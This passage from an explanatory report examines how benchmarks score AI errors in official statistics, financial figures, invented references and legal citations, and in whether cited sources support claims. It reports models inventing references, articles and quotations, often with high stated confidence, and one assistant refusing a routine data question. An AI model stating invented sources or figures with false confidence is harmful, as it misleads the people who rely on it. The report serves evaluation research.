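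| Data revision | 510 staff last year, corrected from 500 | 500 staff last year |
| Definition | 527 employees, equal to 480 full-time posts | 480 employees |
| Arithmetic | From 1,200 to 1,260 is a rise of 5 percent | 4.8 percent, from dividing the increase by 1,260 |
| Rounding | From 1,050 to 1,200 is a rise of 14.3 percent | 14.2 percent, from cutting off the extra digits |

In several of these rows, the wrong answer is a real number from the agency's own reports. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error in its test on filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An answer about a company's revenue by region gave the right percentages, 70 and 65, but swapped their years, so a fall of five percentage points became a rise.

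Errors of definition are common in economic statistics because many series have similar names. In *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, Tebrake (2025) considers a request for "some economic growth and inflation indicators" for the G7 countries. His slides show 20 possible sources, including the OECD, Bloomberg and national statistical offices. They also list measures that the request could mean, including gross domestic product (GDP), gross domestic income and two price indicators for GDP.

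An answer can also contain more than one of these errors, and the counts by type then depend on the order in which errors are checked. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) classified each wrong answer by the first check it failed. An answer with both the wrong country and the wrong unit therefore counts only as a wrong selection.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

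Suppose the record is growth of 5.7 percent and seven systems each give a different answer. Four reasonable-looking rules give four different scores:

| Answer, in percent | Exact match | Within 0.05 points | Same when rounded to a whole number | Within 2 percent of the record, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5.74 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5.8 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
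| 6 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 0.057 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 5,700 | No | No | No | Yes |
| −5.7 | No | No | No | No |
| **Share correct** | **14%** | **29%** | **57%** | **71%** |

Wang's rule, in the last column, accepts an answer that is within 2 percent of the reference answer, either as given or after being multiplied by 100, 0.01, 1,000 or 0.001. The rescaling is useful for FinQA, which stores its reference answers as decimal fractions, while models usually answer in percent. FinQA is a widely used set of questions that financial analysts wrote about the filings of large American companies. Between 58 and 61 percent of the answers that Wang graded as correct matched only after rescaling. One model, Qwen3-8B, scored 69.9 percent under this rule and would have scored less than 30 percent without rescaling.

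Wang examined the answers that were accepted because of rescaling. In 96 to 98 percent of cases, the question asked for a percentage or a ratio, so the two forms of the number meant the same thing. Most of the others differed by a factor of a thousand, and whether they were correct depended on the unit in the filing. They made up about 1 percent of all FinQA answers, but 3 to 5 percent in TAT-QA, a similar test on annual reports. Rescaling doesn't change a number's sign, so answers with the wrong sign always fail.

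A tolerance of 2 percent also allows much larger absolute errors in large figures than in small ones. It allows an error of 1 billion dollars for a company with revenue of 50 billion, but only 0.004 percentage points for an economy that grew by 0.2 percent, which is far finer than anything a statistical office publishes. Necula instead gave each question a tolerance suited to the unit in which Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes the figure. This seems the better rule for official statistics, because the last published digit indicates how precise the figure is meant to be.

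The instructions given to the model can affect the score as much as the tolerance does. In the first experiment, Necula did not tell the model how to label units or ranking entries. Some answers gave Eurostat's code for a unit where the scoring program required the words "million euro", so they failed even though every figure was right. Necula then added the missing instructions and reran the experiment with the same model, questions and scoring code. The score in one condition was 23.4 percentage points higher.

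Jiang and colleagues use three judge models to make the comparison and label each answer as correct, partial, incorrect or a failure. An answer must be both accurate and complete to count as correct. On questions about a single document, GPT-5 with web search got 43.0 percent correct. Another 41.4 percent of its answers were partial, meaning that they left out something important but contained no errors, and 15.4 percent contained factual errors. Many of the questions are about strategy or risk rather than figures, so these percentages don't measure numerical accuracy.

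Another option is a graded rubric, which awards marks for parts of an answer. In *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026) give judge models a separate rubric for each kind of task in CNFinBench, a test built largely on Chinese financial material. In one task, a model has to extract figures such as interest rates from a text and use them to calculate others. A rubric for this kind of task can give partial credit to an answer that uses the right formula but misreads one input. This helps developers see what to fix, but the person who asked for the figure still gets the wrong one.

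### Tests on official statistics

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) tested ChatGPT on one of its own publications. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, report that general-purpose assistants often give plausible but incorrect statistics. The blog Conversable Economist describes their experiment in detail. The prompt asked for a table of economic growth rates for the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, in a standard spreadsheet format, with data from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The researchers entered it 25 times:

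| Condition | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 10 | 34% |
| A new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| Same conversation, with the latest *World Economic Outlook* loaded | 5 | 14% |

The researchers must have scored something smaller than a whole table, most likely each growth rate. Marking ten whole tables right or wrong can only give multiples of 10 percent, and marking five can only give multiples of 20. Each table should contain 56 growth rates, for seven countries and eight years, so 34 percent would be about 190 of 560. The blog gives no version for ChatGPT, so the result cannot be assigned to a particular model.

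ChatGPT scored lowest when it had been given the document with the correct figures. This score is best compared with the 34 percent in the first row, since both sets of runs took place within a single conversation. But the comparison is weak because the model can repeat a table that is already in the conversation. The ten runs in the first row may therefore provide little more evidence than one run, and the same applies to the five runs with the document loaded. The experiment shows that supplying the source document does not guarantee correct figures, but it is too small to establish that doing so makes them worse.

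For the same reason, the 17 percent result from separate conversations is the most informative of the three. Some of the errors in those conversations may be figures from an older issue, because the IMF revises its growth rates between issues.

Revisions also complicate the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025). On 4 and 5 June 2025, its two authors asked a range of chatbots and search tools for the quarterly change in UK GDP in 1973. They took a series from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) as the record. Some of the answers, in percent, were:

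| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Microsoft Copilot, first attempt | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Microsoft Copilot, second attempt | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Perplexity gave different figures every time. Claude found the right sources but did not answer, and ChatGPT answered the first time but refused the second. The score for ChatGPT's first answer depends on the scoring method. The answer is wrong if the table is scored as a whole, half right if each figure is scored separately, and entirely right if errors of up to 0.1 points are allowed. The authors thought it deserved an A−.

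They also found two ONS pages with different figures for what seemed to be the same measure, apparently because the ONS had revised the first two quarters of 1973 between 2018 and 2025. ChatGPT's answer differs from the record in those two quarters, so it may have reported the older official figures. If so, a scorer who used the older page would have given ChatGPT full marks and failed Gemini. One question put to mid-2025 products is weak evidence of how often today's assistants are wrong, but scorers still have to choose which edition of the statistics to use.

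Necula's experiment, which finished on 2 September 2026, is larger and better controlled. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs that fetched data from Eurostat and calculated an answer, such as the gap between female and male unemployment. The model attempted each of 30 tasks three times under four conditions. An answer counted as correct only if the program ran and the dataset, data selection, form of the result, values and unit were all right.

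| What the model received | Correct | Programs that ran | Wrong answers among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the name of the dataset | 27.8% | 78.9% | 64.8% |
| Also a description of the dataset | 51.1% | 76.7% | 33.3% |
| Also up to three attempts, with error messages | 76.7% | 100% | 23.3% |
| The same number of attempts, without error messages | 76.7% | 96.7% | 20.7% |

The description listed Eurostat's codes for countries, age groups, units and so on. With it, the number of runs that selected the wrong data fell from 39 to four out of 90. Error messages did not improve results beyond the gain from extra attempts. This makes sense, because a program can fetch nominal instead of real GDP without crashing, in which case there is no error message.

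Even under the best conditions, about one in five programs that ran gave a wrong answer with no warning. Of the 21 failures in the third row of the table, nine had the wrong form (such as a badly structured ranking), six had the wrong unit, four had wrong values, and two selected the wrong data.

### Tests on company accounts

Tests on company accounts require more calculation, because analysts often want ratios and growth rates that do not appear in the filing. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tables from annual reports. According to Panda's summary of the results in *FINVERBENCH* (2026), the best models got 95.6 percent of simple lookups right but almost none of the calculations that involved several variables.

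Newer results on arithmetic look very different. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 financial calculations of eight types. Mistral-7B got 29 percent right. OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted only the first 50 and got 98 percent of those right. The paper also reports 100 percent for the programming language Python, but that score was guaranteed because Python calculated the reference answers.

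Much of the gap between the two tests probably comes from the difference in tasks. A model working from an annual report has to find every input before calculating, and one misread cell makes the result wrong. FinVeriQA's problems were generated for the test, so they seem to measure little besides calculation. If that is right, arithmetic is no longer the main weakness of strong models, although small models still need a calculator.

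Fin-RATE's results also suggest that much of the difficulty lies in finding the right material. When Jiang and colleagues supplied the relevant passages, GPT-5 with web search answered 43.0 percent of single-document questions fully and correctly. When GPT-5 used passages chosen by a search system, its best result on a sample of 500 questions was 26.2 percent. Human experts reached 92.4 percent on the full set. GPT-5 made factual errors in 15.4 percent of its answers to single-document questions, 23.7 percent for questions that followed one company over several years, and 28.6 percent for comparisons between companies.

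Stock prices are the clearest example of figures that a model cannot be expected to know. Mistral-7B's prices for ten large companies were off by 210 percent without access to market data, and the error fell to zero when the model had a live quote.

When companies round the amounts in their accounts, no check can detect a discrepancy smaller than the rounding. Panda planted errors in the financial statements of 43 large American companies and asked models to detect them. One model found every error when the statements gave exact amounts, but only 79.0 percent when Panda rounded the amounts as companies usually do.

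### Fetching and checking figures outside the model

Since a language model can misremember or miscopy a number, some developers use other software to fetch or check it. StatGPT, which the IMF developed with the software company EPAM, does this for official statistics. As the Market Research Society described it in 2025, it works in four steps:

1. The user asks a question in ordinary language.
2. A language model translates the question into a structured query. The query uses SDMX, a standard format in which statistical agencies exchange data.
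3. The system sends the query to the agency that publishes the data, and the agency's server returns the figures in a machine-readable file.
4. A language model uses the file to answer the question.

Tebrake and colleagues claim that this method retrieves the exact published figures "every time". That is plausible for the third step, which uses no language model. But if the fourth step still works as the Market Research Society described, the figures then pass through a language model again, which could miscopy one. The Society had seen only demonstrations of StatGPT, which was not connected to its preferred UK sources at the time.

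Proof-Carrying Numbers, a protocol that Solatorio developed at the World Bank, is designed to catch copying errors before the user sees them. A retrieval program first collects the relevant data records. Each record has an identifier, an indicator, a country or other entity, a date, a value and a unit. One record might give GDP growth in the Philippines in 2024 as 5.7 percent. The language model then writes its answer and attaches a record's identifier to each number. A separate program looks up the record and compares the two values. The interface marks a number "verified" if it passes this check and shows a warning if it fails. A number without an identifier gets no mark.

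The application or the publisher of the data sets the comparison rule in advance. The rule may require an exact match, which would suit drug doses, or allow rounding to a given number of decimals. It may also allow a change of scale, so that "5.7 thousand" matches 5,700. Under Solatorio's definition of this last option, the program checks only whether multiplying by some permitted factor gives the recorded value, so a careless implementation could accept "5.7" even when the word "thousand" is missing.

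A fourth option allows a margin of error if the sentence contains a word such as "about". With $\hat{v}$ for the number in the answer and $v^*$ for the recorded value, the condition is

$$|\hat{v} - v^*| \le \max(\delta, \rho\,|v^*|)$$

where δ is a fixed margin and ρ a proportional one. If δ is 0.1 points and ρ is 2 percent, the margin around 5.7 is 0.114, so "about 5.8 percent" passes while a plain "5.8 percent" does not. For growth of 0.2 percent the fixed margin of 0.1 applies, which avoids the absurdly narrow tolerance that a purely proportional rule gives to small figures.

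The interface assigns the mark, so the language model cannot produce one by writing "verified" or printing a tick beside a number. The method's weakness is that the program can only check numbers to which the model has attached an identifier. Figures that the model calculates, such as the difference between two countries' growth rates, have no record of their own unless the retrieval program supplies one, so they will appear without a mark even when they are correct.

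### Correct figures from the wrong series

Both designs can return an accurately copied figure from the wrong data series. If a user asks about real growth but StatGPT's query requests nominal growth, the agency's server will return nominal growth. Proof-Carrying Numbers would then mark the figure as verified, because it matches its record. The protocol also compares only numbers and units, not the words around them. A claim that inflation was 5.7 percent would pass if it were attached to a record of 5.7 percent GDP growth, because the number and unit match.

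Necula's experiment gives some idea of how often this could happen. All the data came straight from Eurostat, yet the model selected the wrong data in nearly half the runs without a description of the dataset. The risk for StatGPT could be lower, because a structured query leaves less room for mistakes than a program written from scratch, or higher, because Necula's tasks named the dataset and an ordinary user's question does not. The sharp improvement once the model had a description supports Tebrake and colleagues' call for agencies to document their data better.

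Rajpurohit and colleagues found the same kind of error in their own system, which does its arithmetic in Python and then checks the written answer. When they asked how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter, the system took figures for AMD, a rival chip maker, from a sample file and presented them as NVIDIA's. The answer passed the check, which tested whether every number appeared in the system's notes and every cited item existed, but not whether the notes were about the right company.

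In a follow-up experiment, the researchers altered one figure in the evidence given to a model. Checking the answers against the altered evidence caught 35 percent of the resulting errors, while checking them against the original passage caught 77 percent. With DeepSeek-R1-8B, a model trained to reason step by step, the shares were 68 and 90 percent. These are best-case results, but the difference suggests that a checking program should use the original filing or dataset rather than the copy given to the model.

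Neither StatGPT nor Proof-Carrying Numbers can determine which edition of revised data a user needs. A record in Proof-Carrying Numbers can include the dataset's version, so a reader can at least see whether a figure for 1973 comes from before or after a revision. Solatorio warns that people may take the verification mark as a guarantee of the whole answer. A careful reader would still check a verified figure's series name, period and edition.

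## Fabrication: tests that count invented references and content

An invented reference or quotation does not exist in any source, whereas a wrong figure is often a real number attributed to the wrong thing, like the AMD revenue that one system presented as NVIDIA's. Studies that publish a "fabrication" or "hallucination" rate usually count other faults as well as invented material.

Three faults commonly appear under these names. An invented item is a paper, an article of law or a quotation that does not exist. An addition is a statement that the source document does not contain. A wrong guess is something real that is not the answer. Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate, for instance, counts wrong guesses whether or not they contain anything invented. An addition can be true. For example, the port agency did move its training school to the coast, but the cited page did not mention the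 move.

### What the answer is compared with

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, sorts hallucinations by what the answer conflicts with. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the text the user supplied, and an extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data. The paper treats factuality, which is correctness about the world, as separate from hallucination.

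Their examples show that a true answer can be a hallucination and that a false one may not be. In the first, a user supplies a document that puts the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and asks where the document says they took place. The answer "Paris" is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document. In the second, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the location of the latest Summer Olympics. This was false by the end of 2024, but it matches the training data, so it is not a hallucination. In the third, a model describes the unique collection of novels at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. This is an extrinsic hallucination, and the only one of the three answers that contains a fabrication.

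Bang and colleagues call output "intrinsic" if it contradicts the supplied text or goes beyond it. *HAD* (2025) explains that older surveys called output intrinsic only if it contradicted the source, and extrinsic if the source could not confirm it. The training school's move would be extrinsic in the older usage but intrinsic in Bang and colleagues' usage, so an "extrinsic hallucination rate" means little without its definition.

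*Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) defines hallucination much more broadly, as any unqualified statement that an expert judges to be incoherent, factually wrong or unverified. Under this definition, a correct statement about who may vote in California is a hallucination if it lacks an adequate source. The paper also describes a clear case of invention, in which a model gave a wrong date for early voting and, when told to show how it had reached the date from an official website, listed a series of pages that did not exist.

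Comparing answers with training data is difficult in practice because outsiders rarely know what the data contain. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. To test for invention, they ask about things that they know do not exist. Any confident description is then an invention, and the scorer doesn't have to search records to prove it.

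### References produced on demand

More often, researchers let a model name items freely and then look them up. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *GHOSTCITE*, asking 13 models for academic references in 40 fields of computer science. Each prompt named a field and a representative paper, and required exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references with authors, title, venue and year. The prompt forbade explanations, apologies and empty lists, so the models had no way to decline.

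A program then searched for each title in DBLP (a computer science bibliography) and Google Scholar, and on the open web if neither had it. It accepted a reference if the title was more than 90 percent similar to the closest result, which allows a difference of a word or two in a long title. Of 331,809 references, 166,876 (50.29 percent) had no match.

The researchers also checked 400 accepted and 400 rejected references by hand. All 400 accepted references were valid, and 392 of the rejected ones were invalid. Of the eight wrongly rejected references, four were not papers, three were works that databases index poorly, and one was from outside the field. If the same 2 percent of all rejections were mistaken, the share of invalid references would fall only to about 49 percent.

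The differences between models were far larger than any error of this size. DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 had the lowest share of invalid references, 14.23 percent, followed by GLM-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 21 to 22 percent. GPT-5 had 50.92 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.47 and Grok 4 Fast 79.98. Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct, a smaller model from Tencent, invented nearly all of its references, 94.93 percent. The developers released these models between December 2024 and September 2025, so the results are weak evidence of which current model is best.

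The overall 50.29 percent also depends on which models contributed the most references. Hunyuan and ByteDance's UI-TARS often broke the required format, and the program could not read those responses. If every model is weighted equally, the average is 53 percent.

Models did better with famous work. In computation and language, a field full of well-known papers on language models, 29 percent of references were invalid, compared with 80 percent in digital libraries. The invalid share also rose with the reference's date, from 28 percent for 2000 to 99 percent for 2025. A model's training data doesn't include papers that appeared after the data ended, so almost any reference it dates to 2025 will be made up.

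### A well-known law and a less-known one

Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, told three freely available models that they could answer "no such article" or say they were unsure, whereas Xu and colleagues gave their models no such option. The test has 120 questions, half on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and half on Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, each in Arabic and English.

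Some questions ask which article governs a subject, such as transfers of data abroad. Others ask the model to confirm a pairing that may be false, for example that Article 20 of the GDPR governs breach notification, when it governs data portability. The remaining 36 questions are traps that have no correct article. One trap asks which article of the Saudi law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach, but that deadline is in the regulations that implement the law. Other traps ask about rights that the GDPR contains and the Saudi law does not, or about Article 32 of the Saudi law, which a later decree repealed.

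Alrajeh's fabrication rate counts responses that cite an existing but wrong article, an article number that does not exist (such as Article 57 of the Saudi law, which has 43 articles), or the repealed article. Abstaining is correct on a trap question, but on a question with an answer it counts against accuracy and not as a fabrication.

| Model | Responses | Accuracy | Fabrication | Fabrication, GDPR only | Fabrication, Saudi law only |
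|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 164 | 60% | 26% | 2% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 153 | 60% | 24% | 8% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 71% | 20% | 0% | 42% |

Limits on free use cut the test short at 372 of 720 planned responses. Gemini's 55 responses are too few to rank it above the others, since its fabrication rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 31 percent. The evidence for a difference between the laws is much stronger. When asked directly for an article, the models were right 94 to 100 percent of the time on the GDPR and 7 to 40 percent on the Saudi law. The language of the question made no consistent difference, which suggests that the models had seen far less about the Saudi law.

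Most of what Alrajeh calls fabrication looks like wrong guessing. The published percentages imply that about 36 of the 90 cases came from traps. The rest came from questions that had a right answer, and the models tended to pick a real article nearby. On the Saudi law, 40 percent of these wrong citations were within three articles of the correct one. Any of them would serve a lawyer badly, but citing a real article for the wrong subject is a factual error, not an invention.

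Even when a model falls for a trap, it has not always invented something. A model that places a right to data portability in some article of the Saudi law has made up a legal provision, but one that attributes the 72-hour deadline to the law has put a real rule in the wrong document. The deadline trap had the highest "fabrication" rate, at six of nine responses. Two of four responses on the repealed article described it as if it were in force, and whether that is invention depends on whether the description matches what the article once said. The rate of outright invention in this test was therefore probably well below 20 percent, though the paper does not count nonexistent articles separately.

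### Additions to documents and overstated interpretation

A system that is given documents can take names and numbers from them. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested such systems on a journalist's task. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers on the campaign to ban TikTok in the United States, and loaded 10, 100 or all 300 of them into ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. They asked five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases.

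One of the researchers then read the answers sentence by sentence. Twelve of the 40 answers (30 percent) contained at least one hallucination: two of 15 from NotebookLM, six of 15 from Gemini and four of ten from ChatGPT, which could not accept all 300 documents. (The paper's results section swaps the counts for Gemini and ChatGPT, but only the counts given here fit its other numbers.) With so few answers, NotebookLM's lower rate could be due to chance.

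The 12 answers contained about 36 hallucinations in total. Several were fabricated quotations, and one was a wrong expansion of an acronym. Nearly all the others were overstated interpretations, of two main kinds. The systems described documents in ways the text did not justify, for example by calling an article "written for a general audience". They also dropped attributions, for example by stating one senator's opinion about TikTok as fact.

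These are arguably fabrications, because the system made up the description of the audience. A reader who quotes it in a news story will be just as embarrassed as one who quotes an invented report. Hagar and colleagues want evaluators to take overconfident interpretation as seriously as factual error, which seems right for newsrooms.

But how serious an error is doesn't determine what kind of error it is. The senator did express the opinion, so it has a basis in the record, but the answer no longer says whose opinion it is. The article may well have been for a general audience. A count of unsupported statements will include both statements. If they were also counted as fabrications, an editor could no longer use that count to see how often a system makes up quotations, which is a different problem with a different remedy.

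One of the five errors that the study graded "alarming" is harder to classify. ChatGPT presented a possible TikTok ban as American lawmakers' response in kind to Chinese policy, a reason the cited document did not mention. This is certainly an addition, but a checker would have to look beyond that document and establish that no lawmaker had given this reason before calling it a fabrication.

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, counts additions on a much larger scale. For its Hallucination Leaderboard, it asks each model to summarise more than 7,700 articles, one at a time, using only the information in each article. A detection model called HHEM then compares each summary with its article and returns a score from 0 to 1, which the OECD describes as the probability that the text is consistent with its source. If the score is below 0.5, the whole summary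 counts as hallucinated. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, excluding articles the model declined to summarise.

This rate includes contradictions and additions, even when the additions are true. If a model adds the correct year of an event that is undated in the article, it has broken the instructions, and the detector should mark the summary down.

When the current edition of Vectara's leaderboard launched in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, a new model that was much stronger at reasoning, had a rate of 13.6 percent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 percent. Newer models have since replaced most of these. The previous edition used 1,000 articles that were generally shorter and easier. Its lowest rate in August 2025 was 0.6 percent, according to a copy on Ecosyste.ms, an index of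 software projects. The lowest rate rose more than fivefold within months, mainly because Vectara made the task harder.

Vectara also sells HHEM, and its own researchers acknowledge that detectors have limitations. Their 2025 paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describes the leaderboard and introduces FaithJudge, a judge model meant to improve automated evaluation by drawing on examples of hallucinations marked by people.

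### Why the rates can't be compared

The four tests differ in almost everything that affects a rate:

| Task | What the system had | Could it decline? | What counted | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List references in computer science | Memory, with a search setting on in some runs | No | No matching title | Reference | 14% to 95% by model |
| Name the article of a law | Memory | Yes | Wrong, nonexistent or repealed article | Response | 20% to 26% by model |
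| Answer questions about TikTok | 10 to 300 documents | Not part of the test | Any unsupported or invented statement | Answer | 30% overall |
| Summarise an article | The article | Yes, and refusals left the count | Detector score below 0.5 | Summary | 3.3% at best |

DeepSeek's 14.2 percent is the share of individual references that were invented, while Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6 percent is the share of whole summaries that failed, so the two rates are not directly comparable. If DeepSeek's inventions were independent, a list of ten would contain at least one invented reference 78 percent of the time. Some of Gemini's summaries may have failed because of a true statement.

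A prompt that demands references from memory encourages fabrication the most, because the model must fill every place on the list. Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between lists of 10, 20 and 30 references, although longer lists might be expected to exhaust the papers a model remembers. They took this as a sign that the limit is the model's knowledge. That may be right, but no model in the study was allowed to return a shorter list, so we can't tell how many of the invented references that option would have prevented.

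Alrajeh's results show that permission to decline is not enough by itself. The models abstained on 89 percent of the GDPR traps but only 50 percent of the Saudi ones. Nemotron's fabrication rate was 2 percent on one law and 53 percent on the other, with the same instructions and scoring. A single rate for Nemotron would mostly depend on how many questions the tester had written about each law.

In the only one of these tests that directly compared answers with and without online search, the average share of invalid references was no lower with search on, although search should help a system look references up. When Xu and colleagues switched it on, the average share went from 52.7 to 54.8 percent, and GPT-5's share rose from 42.5 to 59.0 percent. However, they switched on step-by-step reasoning at the same time, and they did both through an intermediary service that may not have activated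 the companies' own search tools. The result is a reason to distrust untested search settings, but it is not evidence about assistants that open the pages they cite.

When a system works from a closed set of documents, it has fewer opportunities to invent content, and a checker can find more kinds of error. Hagar and colleagues could compare every sentence with the documents, so they caught dropped attributions and unsupported claims about audiences. Checking only whether cited titles exist would have missed these errors.

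Tests of models are also a poor guide to how many invented references reach readers. Xu and colleagues ran their program on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. After checking the results by hand, they could not trace 603 references, about three in 10,000. The share of papers with at least one untraceable or seriously misreported reference averaged 0.89 percent from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61 percent in 2025. Growing use of AI is a likely cause, but the researchers could not tell which of these references a model had written.

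### What an existence check can detect

An existence check looks up a cited item and reports whether it found it. It works best on wholly invented references. For example, a 2025 conference paper cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, which Xu and colleagues could not find anywhere. All 400 accepted references that they checked by hand were valid, so the check seems to accept few wholly invented papers.

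However, the check covered only the title, so a reference with a real title but invented authors, the wrong year or a dead link would pass. Xu and colleagues accept that their count is therefore probably a lower limit. A stricter check would also compare the other details, but it would reject more references with harmless errors.

A failed search does not prove that an item is invented. When the program ran on published papers, it flagged 2,530 references, of which only 739 (29 percent) were invalid. On references written by models, 98 percent of its rejections were correct. The rates differ because invented references are much rarer in published papers. The program wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand published references, but these false alarms still outnumbered the invented references. Sixteen research assistants needed about a month to sort through the flags.

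Of the 739 invalid references, 136 were to real works with wrong details. Sixteen papers cited AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, under a garbled title that may have come from a website's "cite" button. If a model learned that title from those papers and repeated it, the reference would fail the lookup. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, this would not be a hallucination, because the answer matches the model's training data.

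A model is no substitute for a database when checking references. Xu and colleagues gave the same 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and the models judged 38 percent correctly on average, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Users also cannot rely on a model's stated confidence. In the legal test, 91 percent of the fabricated citations came with a stated confidence of at least 0.8 out of 1.

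Existence checks are less useful for citations to law, because a law has few articles and nearly every number a model might cite belongs to a real one. A program can reject Article 57 of a law with 43 articles, but it will accept Article 13, which the models wrongly cited 12 times. Alrajeh suggests looking up every cited article in the official text before the user sees the answer, as the test's scoring program does, and expects this to turn nearly all fabrications into warnings. That seems too optimistic, because the scoring program already has the right answer to each question and an assistant in ordinary use does not. The assistant would have to compare the article's text with the user's question.

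Quotations from a closed set of documents are easier to check. A program can search all 300 TikTok documents for the exact words and flag any quotation it does not find. It would miss a genuine quotation attributed to the wrong person, and also a senator's opinion restated as fact, because that contains no quotation to look up.

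## Evidential support: tests of whether the cited source bears out the claim

A real source can still fail to support the claim it is cited for. Suppose an answer states that the port agency moved its training school to the coast in March, and links to a web page. A checker needs to know whether the link opens, whether the page is about the training school, whether it reports a move to the coast, and whether it gives the date as March. The later checks take more work, because a program can test a link in seconds but someone has to read the page to find that it gives the date as May.

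### Citation precision and citation recall

A claim can have several citations or none, so researchers use one score for citations and another for claims:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their citations fully support}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Citation recall is the evidential support score from the first section, extended to claims with more than one citation. It differs from ordinary recall, which measures omissions. *MedCite* (2025), a framework for medical answers, uses both citation scores. Four claims about the port agency show how they work:

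| Claim | Citations | What the cited pages contain | Full support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections rose from 1,200 to 1,260 | 2 | One page has the old total, the other has the new one | Yes, together |
| The agency spent 48 million euros | 3 | Each page has the amount | Yes |
| It moved its training school to the coast | 1 | Nothing about the move | No |
| A new director took office | 0 | | No |

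Two of the four claims have full support, so citation recall is 50 percent. Precision depends on how the scorer treats the two pages cited for the first claim, since neither supports the whole claim alone. If only complete support counts, three of the six citations pass (50 percent). If support for a necessary part of the claim also counts, five pass (83 percent).

A system can raise its precision by adding citations where they are easiest to find. Three more links to pages with the agency's budget would raise precision to 67 or 89 percent, depending on the rule, but recall would stay at 50 percent. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has two citations for the word "novel" and three for the title, which was already in the question. Its citation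 precision could be perfect even though it has no citation for "three months", the only fact the user wanted.

### Working links and unsupported claims

Cited pages are often on the same topic as a claim but don't support it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a long report with citations. A program extracted each sentence and its links from the reports and fetched the linked pages. A judge model then decided whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. A citation failed the second test if the page contradicted the sentence, lacked the facts or left the judge uncertain. The paper calls the result of this test "factual accuracy", but it measures evidential support, because the judge compared the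 sentence only with the cited page.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

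For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94 percent of links worked, and all 11 commercial models cited pages on the right topic more than 80 percent of the time. The share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 24 to 77 percent. GPT-5.4 ranked second on relevance but tenth on support. At least 46 of every 100 citations in its reports led to a page that was on the right topic but did not support the sentence. A reader who checks only the page's topic will miss this kind of failure.

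Some of the failures may come from the scoring. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it. Some writers cite that way, but others use the citation to support only the last sentence, and a model that follows the second convention would lose marks for the earlier sentences. The sample also seems smaller than the 130 questions the paper describes. Each model's success rate, the share of questions for which it produced valid citations, is a multiple of one thirtieth, which fits 30 questions but not 130. The three open models succeeded on only 17 to 40 percent of the questions, so their scores are based on few reports.

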